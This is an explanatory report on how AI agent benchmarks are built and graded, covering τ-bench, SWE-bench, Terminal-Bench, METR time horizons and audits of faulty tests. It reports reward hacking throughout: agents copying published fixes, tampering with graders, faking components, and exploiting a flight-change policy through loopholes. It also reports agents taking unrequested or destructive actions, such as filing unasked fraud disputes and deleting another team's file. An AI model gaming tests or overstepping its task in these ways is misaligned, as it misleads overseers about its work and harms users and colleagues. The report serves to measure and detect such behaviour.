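In 2024, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. Sierra reports that leading models now routinely exceed 80% on the shop, airline and technical support tasks. On OpenRouter's airline leaderboard, GPT-5.1 led with 80.0% in November 2026, but the top 28 entries were within four points of each other. One model's score often varies by two or three points between runs, so the order of the top entries is largely due to chance.

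The banking tasks are harder. Artificial Analysis ranks Qwen3.8 Max first with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7%. Scores are lower still when an agent has to succeed every time, which is measured by pass^k, the chance that all k trials of a task succeed. GPT-5.5 scored 37.4% on the banking tasks with a single attempt, but 20.6% when all four of four attempts had to succeed. On the older tasks, voice agents improved from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, according to Sierra's *τ-voice*, but text agents reached about 85%.

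### A "failure" that helped the customer

In one airline task, a customer wants to change a basic economy flight, which the policy forbids. The benchmark's expected outcome is a refusal. Claude Opus 4.5 noticed that the policy allowed any passenger to change cabin, and allowed passengers in other cabins to change flights, so it proposed upgrading the customer first and then changing the flight. The run failed because the database no longer matched the expected final state.

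Anthropic has described this result in different ways. *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (2025) calls the solution legitimate, and Anthropic's engineers' guide considers it better for the user than a refusal. The customer would have had to pay for the upgrade but could have travelled on the day they needed. The model's system card, a report on its abilities and safety, is more critical. It says the model followed the letter of the instructions but not their spirit, since the airline evidently meant to prevent such changes. In some runs the model also got around the rule by cancelling the booking and making a new one.

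This is a poor test case because both readings are reasonable, so two experts could disagree about the verdict. When Anthropic explicitly stated in the policy that no way of changing the flight was acceptable, the model stopped using the loopholes. After the company corrected this and other faults in the airline tasks, Opus 4.5's score rose from 70.1% to 87.8%, and the older Sonnet 4.5's from 70.0% to 77.4%. The original tasks had not shown this difference of about ten points between the two models.

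### Grading the outcome or the path

Anthropic's engineers generally advise grading what an agent produced rather than the path it took, because agents regularly find valid routes that the test's author didn't foresee. If the assistant finds the kettle order by email address, a test that requires a search by order number would wrongly fail it. Grading the outcome can also fail a valid solution if the test's author didn't foresee that outcome. In the airline task, Opus 4.5 was free to choose its route but failed because the test accepted only one final state.

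An outcome check can also pass a run that succeeded by luck. Suppose a customer mentions that the kettle cost $40, and the assistant refunds $40 without looking up the order. The database is correct this time, but the next customer could claim $400. A run can also pass despite breaking a rule. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can pass τ-bench even if it issues a return without first asking for the customer confirmation that the policy requires. When the right response is to refuse, the database only has to stay unchanged. OpenRouter points out that an agent that refused to help any customer would therefore pass those tasks.

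Unrequested changes are easier to catch. Sierra found that many models did what the bank's customer wanted but also did something extra, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer had asked only for a replacement card. The dispute changes the database, so the run fails the outcome check. Reading another customer's records doesn't change the database, so it shows up only in the trace.

A path check doesn't have to prescribe every step. The retailer could require only that the assistant confirm the customer's identity before any refund and take the amount from the order. Anthropic's example of a test for a refund agent combines the two approaches. It checks that the database holds a processed refund, that the agent called the tool for verifying identity, and that the agent refunded no more than $100.

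Some rules are better built into the tools. In τ-bench, a tool rejects any payment method that isn't in the customer's profile. If the retailer's refund tool refuses to run until the identity check has succeeded, the assistant can't skip that step, and the team can test the tool with ordinary code. It's harder to build in a check that the customer agreed to the refund, because people agree in many different ways. A person or an LLM judge has to read the conversation to check that.

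## How does the evaluation of a coding agent work?

The retailer's coding agent receives an issue and returns a patch, which the team can judge by running the code. Much of the material for these evaluations already exists, because engineers have spent years fixing issues in the same repository and writing tests for their fixes. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang et al., 2023) is a benchmark of 2,294 tasks built from such records in 12 popular open-source Python projects. A company can build a test suite from its own repository in the same way.

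### One task from start to finish

Suppose a customer complained that a discount code disappeared when she changed her delivery address, and an engineer fixed the bug in a pull request that changed two files and added a test. The test puts a $40 kettle in the basket, applies a 10% code, changes the address and checks that the price is still $36.

To turn this into a task, the team restores the repository to its state just before the fix. It puts this version in a container, an isolated environment with the operating system, libraries and settings the code needs, so that every trial starts from the same conditions.

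The team then checks that the task works. It adds the engineer's new test without the fix and runs all the relevant tests. The new test fails because the bug is still there and the price goes back to $40. The team then adds the fix and runs the tests again, and the new test passes. A test that fails before the fix and passes after it is a **fail-to-pass test**, and one that passes both times is a **pass-to-pass test**. If a task has no fail-to-pass test, the team discards it, because the test results would not show whether the bug had been fixed.

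The agent gets the text of the issue and the restored repository. It can search and edit the files and run the existing tests, but it can't see the engineer's fix or the new test, which is called a **hidden test**. The container must not hold anything from earlier trials. Anthropic's engineers saw Claude gain an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by reading the history of code changes left by previous trials.

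When the agent has finished, the grading program applies its patch to the restored code and runs the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests. Suppose there are 51 pass-to-pass tests, the median number in SWE-bench. Three possible patches might fare as follows:

| What the patch does | New test | 51 existing tests | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the code when the address changes | Passes | All pass | Resolved |
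| Keeps the code, even after it has expired | Passes | One fails | Not resolved |
| Shows the discount but charges the full price | Fails | All pass | Not resolved |

The **resolved rate** is the share of tasks for which the patch applies and every test passes. An agent that resolves 120 of 200 tasks has a resolved rate of 60%. There is no partial credit, so the second patch scores zero even though it passes 51 of 52 tests. That seems right here, since the patch would let customers keep using expired codes. A patch doesn't have to resemble the engineer's, as long as it passes the tests.

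### From 2% to over 80%

Jimenez and colleagues began with about 90,000 pull requests and kept 2.5% of them. They selected those that resolved an issue, changed the test files and were merged into the project's code. They then dropped any that failed to install or run, or that had no fail-to-pass test. This favours bugs that an engineer can write a test for. If the retailer built its suite this way, the suite would include few complaints about a confusing button or an ugly page. The tasks are also fairly small. The human fixes changed an average of 33 lines in 1.7 files, in repositories that averaged 438,000 lines.

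The best model in 2023, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. It wrote each patch in one attempt from files picked by a keyword search and could not run anything, so it was not working as an agent. In almost half of the tasks, a search limited to 27,000 tokens found none of the files that the human fix had changed. Poor search was only part of the problem, since Claude 2 resolved just 4.8% of the tasks when it received exactly the right files. In the main test, only 43% of its patches could be applied to the code.

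In 2024 OpenAI and the SWE-bench team released SWE-bench Verified, a revised version of the benchmark. According to *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024), it was a response to overly specific tests, vague issue descriptions and complicated setup requirements. Some faulty tasks remained, but Verified became a standard measure, and leading agents eventually passed 80%. Scores rose from 2% because models improved, harnesses let them search the repository and run code, and the tasks had fewer faults.

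### Why software suits automatic grading

Engineers write tests to protect their own code, and a benchmark developer can reuse those tests to grade any patch a coding agent writes, at almost no extra cost. The support assistant's team has to pay an expert to label conversations, and each label applies only to the reply the expert read.

Software is also easy to copy. A container can hold nearly everything relevant to the discount bug, and the team can start a thousand identical copies. The support assistant's environment is harder to copy because it includes a customer, whom the team can only imitate.

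Tests check how code behaves, but engineers also care about how it is written. In a hypothetical task from Anthropic's guide, an agent has to fix a login page that accepts an empty password. Two tests check that the page rejects empty and missing passwords. Other programs scan the code for errors and security weaknesses without running it, and an LLM judge grades its quality against a rubric. Another check confirms that the security log recorded a blocked attempt. The guide says most teams use only the tests and the rubric, and add other checks as needed.

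### Grading the state of a machine

Some of a coding agent's work doesn't end in a patch. The retailer might ask it to move the order database to a new server or find out why last night's backup failed. Terminal-Bench, a public benchmark led by Stanford University and the Laude Institute, tests this kind of work. The agent controls a computer by typing commands, and the grader examines the state of the computer after the agent finishes. Earlier tasks included building the Linux operating system's core from source code and training a machine-learning model.

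In version 3.0, the Terminal-Bench team separated the agent's container from the grader's. When a trial ends, the software copies the required files from the agent's container to the grader's, where the tests run. The separation makes it harder for an agent to tamper with its grading. The files can be database snapshots, mathematical proofs, engineering drawings or musical scores. For the retailer's database, the tests could count the orders on the new server and look up a few of them.

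Agents are allowed to use the internet during these tasks. The developers tell them not to look for solutions to the specific task and report that this works surprisingly well. This instruction is a weaker safeguard than cutting off access, and the developers later removed two tasks because their solutions had become public.

Snorkel AI, a company that supplies data and benchmarks, lists five versions of the benchmark between May 2025 and August 2026, from 1.0 with 80 tasks to 4.0 with 66. One reason for the revisions was faulty tasks. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) reports defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Fixing them raised agents' scores by up to 12 points but hardly changed their ranking. The other reason was that the tasks had become too easy to distinguish between the best models. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 were 4.9 points apart on version 2.1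 but 12.7 points apart on the harder 3.0.

Terminal-Bench's version numbers now show whether old results need to be rerun or regraded after a change. A new first number, as in 4.0, means the tasks or the agent's environment have changed and every agent has to run again. A new second number, as in 4.1, means only the grading has changed, so evaluators can regrade the old files without new runs. A third number covers changes that leave the results valid. A company could number its own suite this way to avoid comparing pass rates from different sets of tasks.

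When Terminal-Bench 3.0 came out in July 2026, the best agents completed about 34% of the tasks. By late November, Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* put Kimi K3.1 Pro first with 67.2%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra with 64.1%. Newer models account for some of this rise, but version 4.0 also fixed 19 tasks, removed eight and allowed eight hours for each of the rest. Version 4.0 has 66 tasks, so the three-point gap between first and third place amounts to about two tasks. Version 4.1 keeps the same tasks and updates the grading.

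### How much does the harness add?

All these scores belong to a model and its harness together, and the studies described earlier disagree about how much the harness matters. Terminal-Bench provides a useful comparison because it has its own general-purpose harness, Terminus 2, and also accepts results from the harnesses that AI companies sell. On version 2.1, Terminal-Bench's leaderboard includes two models that ran in both:

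| Model | The company's own harness | Terminus 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4% (Codex CLI) | 78.2% | 5.2 points |
| Fable 5 | 83.1% (Claude Code) | 80.4% | 2.7 points |

Each score has a margin of about two points, so the difference for GPT-5.5 is more likely to be real than the one for Fable 5. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, shows almost no difference. Snorkel AI lists it at 87.4% in Codex CLI, and Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) lists it at 87.27% in Terminus 2. The two organisations' setups may have differed in more than the harness. Both scores are also close to the top of the benchmark, so few solvable tasks are left and a harness can't add much. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models.

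Much larger jumps usually have more than one cause. Opus 4.5's score on the CORE-Bench benchmark rose from 42% to 95% after Anthropic fixed errors in the tasks and grading and switched to a less restrictive harness, so it's unclear how much of the increase came from the harness.

Someone comparing two models should run both in the same harness. But the retailer is choosing a product, so it should test the exact combinations of model and harness it might use.

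### Answering questions about code

Engineers also ask coding agents questions, such as "Why does the checkout sometimes charge for delivery twice?" The answer is an explanation, so there is no patch to test. SWE-Atlas, a set of benchmarks from the data company Scale AI, includes 124 technical questions like this, and graders score the answers against a rubric. The rubric for the delivery question might require the answer to name the function that adds the charge, explain that it runs again when a payment fails, and mention that gift orders are not affected.

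As with the support assistant's replies, someone has to check the grader's verdicts against an expert's. Unlike the assistant, a coding agent can run the code to confirm its explanation before answering.

Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* combines SWE-Atlas questions with Terminal-Bench 4.1 and FrontierCode, which measures whether a project's maintainers would accept the agent's change. Each agent attempts every task three times. The three benchmarks count equally toward the total, and two agents with the same total can have different strengths. If the retailer mainly wants patches, the separate scores are more useful, since a third of the total comes from answering questions.

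### How long a task can an agent complete?

A resolved rate depends on how hard the tasks are, so 60% on one benchmark may be more impressive than 80% on another. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's **time horizon** is the task length, in human time, at which it is predicted to succeed 50% of the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. For most tasks, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt the task as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which for people who needed one, two and four hours is two hours. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. The curve can be written as:

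chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the time horizon, and b describes how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the agent has a 50% chance of success. If h is eight hours and b is 1, the agent should complete 80% of two-hour tasks but only a third of 16-hour tasks.

The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so it isn't 50% on every task at the horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

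*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reported a horizon of around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and found that the leading models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which means growth of about tenfold a year, compared with about 3.3 times at the earlier rate. They also found that public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them.

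Horizons this long are difficult to measure. A 27-hour task takes a professional more than three working days, and METR needs many such tasks to fit the curve accurately. Its earlier suite had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and METR considered any horizon above 16 hours on that suite unreliable. METR (2026) found that confidence intervals often extended by a factor of two in each direction, and that fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35%. The trend is better established than any one model's horizon, because at the current pace an error of a factor of two corresponds to less than four months of progress.

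These hours may not apply to the retailer's own issues, because METR's tasks are self-contained and the people who time them are new to the code. An issue that takes an engineer who knows the checkout system half an hour might take a newcomer two hours, and METR would count it as a two-hour task. Real issues also depend on past conversations and unwritten habits, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. The retailer can use the horizon to estimate what size of job is worth trying, but it needs to test the agent on its own tasks to find out whether the agent succeeds.

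### Private suites at companies that make coding tools

Companies that sell coding tools also need to test behaviour that a resolved rate doesn't measure. Claude Code's developers wrote tests for concise answers and file edits before they tested for over-engineering, an order that makes sense because over-engineering is harder to grade. A script can count the words in an answer or compare a file before and after an edit. But if the agent rebuilds the retailer's whole basket system to fix the discount bug, all 52 tests may still pass. To catch that, a grader has to judge how much code the task needed.

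Anthropic has tried several ways of dividing evaluation work and found it most effective to have a dedicated team run the testing infrastructure while subject experts and product teams write most of the tasks. Bolt, whose agent builds apps, started testing systematically only after the agent was in wide use, and took three months to build its evaluation system. The system scans the code, uses a browser agent to try out the finished app, and uses LLM judges to check whether the agent followed its instructions.

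A private suite can become outdated when agents start working in a new way, as Qodo's single-attempt tests did. Suppose two models write a correct patch on the first attempt 60% of the time. After reading the error messages, one repairs half of its failed patches and the other only a tenth. A single-attempt test scores both at 60%, but as agents they would reach 80% and 64%. Qodo responded by building a new set of tests that let the model work as an agent.

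Google's engineers test small actions separately. In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, Mullen and Gunderman (2026) describe teams that run a benchmark and see the score move by a few points without knowing why. A behavioural test instead checks for one visible action, such as asking a question when a request is unclear or checking a build file after changing it. In Mullen and Gunderman's sample code, a user asks about the weather in Mountain View, California, and the test passes if the agent used web search, regardless of how it worded the answer.

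They suggest starting with a recent mistake, such as an agent that declared a job finished without running the tests. For a simple task, the test can require a particular tool call. For a complex task, where an agent may find a good approach that nobody expected, they prefer to have an LLM judge assess whether the agent's steps solved the problem safely. Because an agent's behaviour varies, they advise running the tests in batches and watching the overall pass rate rather than blocking a code change over one failed run.

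With enough of these tests, a model can revise the agent's instructions on its own until a failing test passes, while the other tests check that the changes haven't broken something else. The revisions are only as good as the tests, so the suite also needs questions that the agent should answer without searching. An agent can also pass a behavioural test by running the retailer's checkout tests, but then ignore the failure they report. Mullen and Gunderman therefore also use end-to-end benchmarks to check whether the agent completed the job.

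## Can the tests in coding benchmarks be trusted?

A resolved rate is only as reliable as the hidden tests used to measure it. Tests can fail a correct patch or pass a bad one, and an agent can sometimes pass them without solving the task. In 2026 OpenAI audited two of the most widely reported coding benchmarks, found serious faults in both and stopped recommending them.

### Tests that reject correct patches

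By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. It was unclear whether the remaining failures were caused by the models or the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. The reviewers found material flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

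In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow, meaning they required a detail that wasn't in the issue. For example, pylint is a program that checks Python code and can also draw diagrams of it. A user had complained that the diagrams didn't reflect type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable should hold. The engineer who fixed this wrote a function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import that function by name. If an agent gives its function another name, the import fails and the tests stop before checking any diagrams. The retailer's discount task would have the same fault if the engineer had written a function named `keep_discount` and the test called it directly, instead of checking that the kettle still costs $36.

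Another 18.8% of the audited tasks had tests that were too wide, because they checked for behaviour the issue didn't ask for. In a task from the mathematics library sympy, the original pull request fixed three problems with one function. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the problem they had been given but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

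The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, which it picked because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs, and an unfair test is one reason a model fails. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16% of the full 500. The true share is probably higher, since the audit did not cover the other 362, but narrow tests should be rarer among tasks that o3 regularly passed. Even 16% matters at the top of the ranking, because an agent that solved every other task and none of these 82 would score 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time.

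A small check by METR seems to contradict this. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) is mainly about whether maintainers would accept patches that pass the tests, but maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed. The patches covered 27 issues, and the tests had wrongly rejected valid work on only one of them (3.7%). With so few issues, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 18%. The two reviews also aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI's engineers judged whether a test could reject a correct solution, while METR's maintainers judged whether it had rejected a particular patch that they would have accepted. Many failed patches are wrong, especially those from older models, so a task can have an unfair test that didn't change the result for the patch under review. METR's check also covered only three projects, which didn't include pylint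 or sympy.

### The replacement had similar faults

In February OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks, 731 of them in its public set. The next day, an independent auditor who had checked 100 random tasks from it objected. The most common fault, the opposite of pylint's, was that many tests barely checked the feature the task asked for. One task was to let users register without an email address, but both tests supplied one. Another task's tests came from a buggy version of the project, so an agent had to reproduce the bug to pass.

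OpenAI reached a similar conclusion five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious, and OpenAI reviewed the flagged tasks twice. In one review, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code before a researcher made the final decision, and 200 tasks (27.4% of all 731) were judged broken. In the other, five engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation. Unlike the February figure, this estimate is a share of all the tasks, but it leaves out any broken ones that the filter missed.

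OpenAI sorted the faults into four types, which affect scores in different directions. At the retailer, they might look like this:

| Fault | Example in the discount task | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict test | The test requires a function called `keep_discount` | Too low |
| Underspecified issue | The test also checks gift orders, which the issue doesn't mention | Too low |
| Low-coverage test | The test checks the price on the screen but not the amount charged | Too high |
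| Misleading issue | The issue asks for a message in one format and the test expects another | Too low |

Even a tiny mismatch between an issue description and its hidden tests can make the issue misleading. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions a task whose description specified one space where the hidden test required two.

The engineers named low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. OpenAI's February audit was unlikely to find many such tasks, because models tend to pass them and the audit covered only tasks that were difficult for o3.

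The model with the top score, 80.3%, passed 587 tasks, but even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 were sound. It must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks. Low-coverage tests can explain about 30 of those. To pass the rest, the model had to guess what the tests required, remember it or look it up.

### Models that remember the answer

**Contamination** occurs when a model's training data includes test cases or their solutions. SWE-bench takes its tasks from public projects, so training data collected from the web can easily include the fixes and the discussions around them.

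OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. It may have learned this from Django's release notes without ever seeing the benchmark, but the effect on the score is the same.

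To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI used GPT-5 to test three other models on every task. It gave GPT-5 the issue, the fix and the tests, and allowed it 15 turns to draw out details that the other model could have learned only in training. A judge model rated how much each answer revealed. In the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5's prompts had not given the answer away, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a fix, including the line numbers, from only the task's ID. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment from another fix word for word. GPT-5.2 reproduced a fix from a short hint.

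This shows that all three models had been trained on some of the solutions, but not how many points that added to their scores. Memorization should help most on tasks with unfair tests, because a model that has memorized the name `get_annotation` can pass where an equally good programmer would fail. OpenAI found fewer and milder cases of memorization on SWE-Bench Pro, where no model reproduced a complete fix.

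The retailer faces less risk of contamination if it builds tasks from its own private repository. Its tests can still be too narrow, because its engineers also wrote them to check one particular fix.

### Agents that cheat

**Reward hacking** means getting a high score in a way the test's designers did not intend, without doing the task. A coding agent might look up the published fix, alter the tests or interfere with the software that grades it. The US standards agency NIST counts a run as cheating if the agent violates the evaluator's intent, even if the instructions did not forbid what it did. This makes sense when the aim is to measure ability. An engineer at the retailer would be glad if the agent found a fix on the web, but nobody has published one for the retailer's own discount bug, so the agent would have to work it out itself.

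Copying can account for a large share of a score. Cursor's study *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain) found that Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix in 63% of the tasks it solved on SWE-Bench Pro. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that copied published fixes on 351 of the tasks it solved. When the researchers blocked its access to GitHub, the site that hosts the projects, it still solved 237 of those tasks, or about two-thirds. The other 114 had added almost 16 points to its score. Not every model copies this often. When Dan and colleagues left the network open for Claude Opus 5, it contacted code-hosting sites in only 5% of its runs.

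Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro in its coding index in June 2026 because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex then rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, which had 73. The new benchmark also had different tasks, so copying may not explain the whole change.

Blocking access is the simplest defence against copying. Dan and colleagues guard against tampering by grading only the agent's patch in a fresh container, much as Terminal-Bench does. Some agents that could not download a component had made a fake one outside the patch, so their work passed in their original container but failed in the fresh one.

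Some tasks need internet access, so evaluators also read the traces. According to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, an AI agent checks passing Terminal-Bench runs by reading the whole trace alongside the task, its tests and its reference solution. If a run involved reward hacking, its score becomes zero. Reading a library's documentation is allowed, as is searching for the solution, not finding it and then working it out. The company publishes the share of runs that lose their pass this way, but warns against comparing these rates between benchmarks because the checks differ.

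The rates also depend on who does the checking. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) points out that both people and LLM judges can be unreliable at spotting reward hacking. It instead plants shortcuts in the tasks and uses software to detect when an agent takes them. Evaluators then know exactly how often agents took the planted shortcuts, but not how often they found others.

The security company Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, reports average rates over 25 scenarios of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that Gemini 3.8 Flash had a rate of 62.8% and that the seven models with the lowest rates were all from OpenAI and Anthropic. In one scenario, an agent that had to free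 up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. These rates are more relevant to how closely the retailer should watch an agent in its own repository than to benchmark scores. They don't show what share of a model's score is false, because the scenarios are not benchmark tasks and an evaluator may catch the cheating.

### Faults that appear only when agents improve

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a post by the team that runs the leaderboard, explains how Claude Opus 4.5's score on the hardest level rose from 42% to 95%. Switching from the standard harness to Claude Code raised the score to 78%. The team then regraded eight tasks by hand and removed one that had become impossible because its data was no longer online, which brought the score to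 95%. The harness therefore accounted for about two-thirds of the increase and the grading changes for the rest.

Some of the grading faults came from a precaution. The benchmark's developers had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within the range expected from those runs. When the code gave the same result every time, the range was a single value, and the grader rejected answers that differed only by a rounding error. Other questions had more than one reasonable interpretation. Nobody had noticed these problems because the best agents scored only about 20% when the benchmark was new, and most failed long before such details mattered.

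Correcting only the tasks that agents fail can make a score too high. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) later examined successful runs too. They found errors in 15 tasks and possible shortcuts in 20, such as reading the answer from an existing file. They fixed or removed these tasks and added ten new ones. The best agents still scored between 97% and 100%, so the earlier success was not mainly due to shortcuts. This is a reason for teams with their own suites to read some passing traces as well as the failing ones.

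### Repairing an old benchmark

Dan and colleagues tried to fix SWE-Bench Pro by repairing 391 of its 731 tasks and discarding 89. Of the repairs, 223 changed only the grading files, often to stop the grader from running tests unrelated to the task, so the two-thirds of tasks that were repaired or discarded had not necessarily all given wrong results.

When a test required something that the task description left out, the engineers added it to the description and did not change the test. In one task, the agent had to list the applications on a Mac. The test required the name "Sample", but the description led agents to report "Sample.app". After the engineers added a sentence about removing the ".app" ending, all five systems they ran solved the task, which none had solved before. To check such a repair, a second engineer who had not seen the original task or the reference patch wrote a solution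 from the new description. The team kept the change only if that solution passed the hidden tests. If a test was wrong or too weak, they usually discarded the task.

The best agent now solves 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks. Some of the improvement came from removing bad tasks and giving agents more information, but the improvement still suggests that flaws in the benchmark caused many of the earlier failures. The repaired version can no longer separate the best agents, though it still distinguishes cheaper ones. It also works as a regression suite, because a failure on a task that every recent agent solves is worth investigating. The repair could not remove contamination, since the projects had published the fixes before the models came out.

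### Writing new tasks and testing the graders

The alternative is to write tasks that have no published solution. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 100 such tasks, built by engineers from the freelance network Toptal. Each engineer chose a codebase they knew, wrote a change request for it and implemented the change themselves. The typical request is only 148 words long, but the typical solution changes 471 lines.

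The developers test each grader before they use it on agents. The engineer's reference solution has to score 100%, while the untouched repository and a patch that only adds a comment have to score zero. For some tasks they also wrote other patches that the grader has to judge correctly. The retailer could check its discount test in the same way:

| Patch | Example | Required result | ExpertCrowd-SWE tasks with such a patch |
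|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | The engineer's own fix | Full score | 100 |
| Inert | Adds a comment to the basket code | Zero | 100 |
| Alternative | Stores the discount code in a different place | Pass | 35 |
| Lazy | Changes the basket page but not the price | Low score | 42 |
| Adversarial | Makes the test pass without keeping the code | Fail | 30 |

The alternative patch would have exposed the pylint fault. A reference solution always has the function name the test requires, so it can't show that the test is too narrow. Sixty-five of the tasks have no alternative patch. To reduce the risk, Vrdoljak and colleagues have the graders check behaviour through each program's public interface, and a senior engineer reviewed every task. However, they have not yet had an independent judge audit the graders on agents' runs.

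ExpertCrowd-SWE gives partial credit but limits the score when certain checks fail. Suppose the discount task gives 50% of the score for keeping the code, 30% for charging the right amount and 20% for showing the discount in the confirmation email. A patch that fails only the charge check would earn 70%. But the task's author can mark that check as a "blocker", so that failing it caps the score at, say, 60%. A stricter check, called a "gate", can reduce the whole score to zero, for example if the agent has edited the repository's existing tests. Failed blockers capped 7.8% of the runs, and failed gates reduced 2.3% to zero.

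Vrdoljak and colleagues published only 24 of the 100 tasks to limit contamination. They compared all 100 with nearly 500,000 records from public benchmarks and found no duplicates. The projects are public, so models have probably seen the surrounding code, but not the changes the tasks require.

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%. These scores don't show how often an agent would succeed on the retailer's issues, because Vrdoljak and colleagues selected tasks that current models found hard. *OWE-Bench (2026)*, an engineering benchmark that also rejected tasks on which leading agents did well, acknowledges that this selection partly explains its low scores and can be unfair to the models used for it. If a team drops every task that one model solves, that model loses the tasks it finds easy, while other models may keep some that they find easy.

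### Publishing the audit with the score

Withholding tasks protects a benchmark from contamination, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the tests. Independent auditors could examine SWE-Bench Pro because its tasks were public. With ExpertCrowd-SWE, they can examine only 24 graders and have to trust the developers on the rest.

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every published score come with an audit trail. It would record who reviewed the tasks and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the developers did about leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner, the developers should also publish the score on that part. Ganhotra criticises OpenAI for announcing how many tasks were broken without publishing its verdict on each one. With those verdicts, anyone could drop the broken tasks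 and recalculate the older scores.

He would apply the same standard to companies' internal benchmarks. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, it reported a rise from 68.5% to 73.1% on an internal test called Expert-SWE but did not disclose what the test contained or how anyone had checked it. A company could keep the tasks secret and still publish most of an audit trail, such as how many tasks reviewers rejected and why. The list of unstated requirements is harder to publish because it could reveal part of the solutions. For a private benchmark, an outside auditor who sees the tasks under a confidentiality agreement would be a reasonable substitute.

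## Is code that passes the tests good enough to use?

Suppose the retailer's coding agent fixes the discount bug and its patch passes all 52 tests. The engineer reviewing the pull request sees that the agent copied the price calculation into a second file instead of calling the existing function. Somebody will eventually change one copy and forget the other, so the engineer would send the patch back, even though a benchmark would count the issue as resolved.

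### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

METR's study of SWE-bench Verified, mentioned earlier for its small check of failed patches, mainly measured how often this happens. METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project. Two worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest, all widely used Python projects. They reviewed 296 pull requests that five AI models had written for 95 issues. Of these pull requests, 265 had passed the hidden tests.

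The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally do, and didn't know whether a person or a model had written the code. They either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave a reason. To find out how strict they were, METR also had them review 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before, and they accepted 68%. On average, they judged the human patches to be 90% of the way to acceptance, so many of these rejections were probably about details on which reviewers differ.

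Maintainers who turn down a third of good human patches will turn down some good AI patches too. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by the human rate. Suppose an agent attempts 100 issues, 60 of its patches pass the tests, and the maintainers accept 24:

adjusted acceptance rate = 24% / 68% = 35%

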